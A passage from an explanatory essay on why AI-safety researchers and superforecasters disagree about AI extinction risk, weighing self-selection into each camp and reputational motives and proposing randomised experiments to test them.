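The correlation that Field found between familiarity with AI safety and concern could arise because people who are already worried are more likely to enter the field. In a group of 10,000 students, 1,000 might already think that AI could well destroy humanity. If a fifth of them went into AI safety, along with one in 200 of the others, the field would have 200 people who were worried from the start and 45 who were not. Its members would worry more than other people and would have read far more about AI risk, even if the reading had changed nobody's mind.

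This kind of sorting may happen on the other side too. Someone who distrusts dramatic predictions and likes to look up past frequencies will probably enjoy forecasting tournaments and do well in them. That person might have doubted the case for AI risk before meeting any other forecasters.

If sorting produced the camps, having them read each other's material should do little to close the gap, because differences in reading did not cause it. The tournaments' results therefore fit sorting better than they fit simple selective exposure. But sorting does not explain why some of the students were worried in the first place. A book or a friend could have persuaded them at 16, in which case early exposure led them into the field, where they encountered more of the same arguments.

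A lottery could help to separate the sorting that happens before people enter AI safety from the effect of working in it. Some AI safety training programmes have more suitable applicants than places. If one of them chose among those applicants at random, researchers could survey everyone beforehand and again a year or two later. The initial difference in beliefs between applicants and similar people who never applied would show how much sorting had already happened. Because all the applicants had selected themselves in the same way, any later difference between those who won a place and those who didn't would show how the programme and the career it led to had changed their beliefs.

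Most applicants would already have read something about AI risk, so researchers could not use the lottery to learn what first made them worry. To find that out, they would have to start with much younger people and record their general outlook as well as their reading.

### Identity and reputation

People may also hold on to a forecast because changing it would harm them personally or professionally. A safety researcher who decided that the risk was 0.1% might have to rethink a career and disappoint close friends. A superforecaster who announced a 25% chance of catastrophe might lose a reputation for keeping calm. Rosenberg and colleagues raise the possibility that such motives contributed to the lack of convergence. These motives could work partly through the search for confirming evidence that Karger and colleagues suspect in the XPT.

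The 2023 forecasts give this explanation only limited support. One concerned participant cut a forecast from 60% to 30%, which someone determined to defend a high number would not do. But someone at 30% still belongs comfortably in the concerned camp, so even that revision may have been easy to make.

Many participants also avoided committing strongly to their figures. Stella, from the concerned camp, described hers as a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate", and Gus considered long-term forecasts of this kind very unreliable. People who talk this way can change a number without much embarrassment, but they may find it harder to change the general attitude that makes them feel part of a group.

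Researchers could test for concern about reputation by telling a random half of the participants that their colleagues would see their final forecasts, and promising the rest secrecy. If the secret forecasts moved further towards the other camp, fear of colleagues' reactions would be part of the explanation. The experiment would not detect attachment to a camp that also shaped people's private beliefs.
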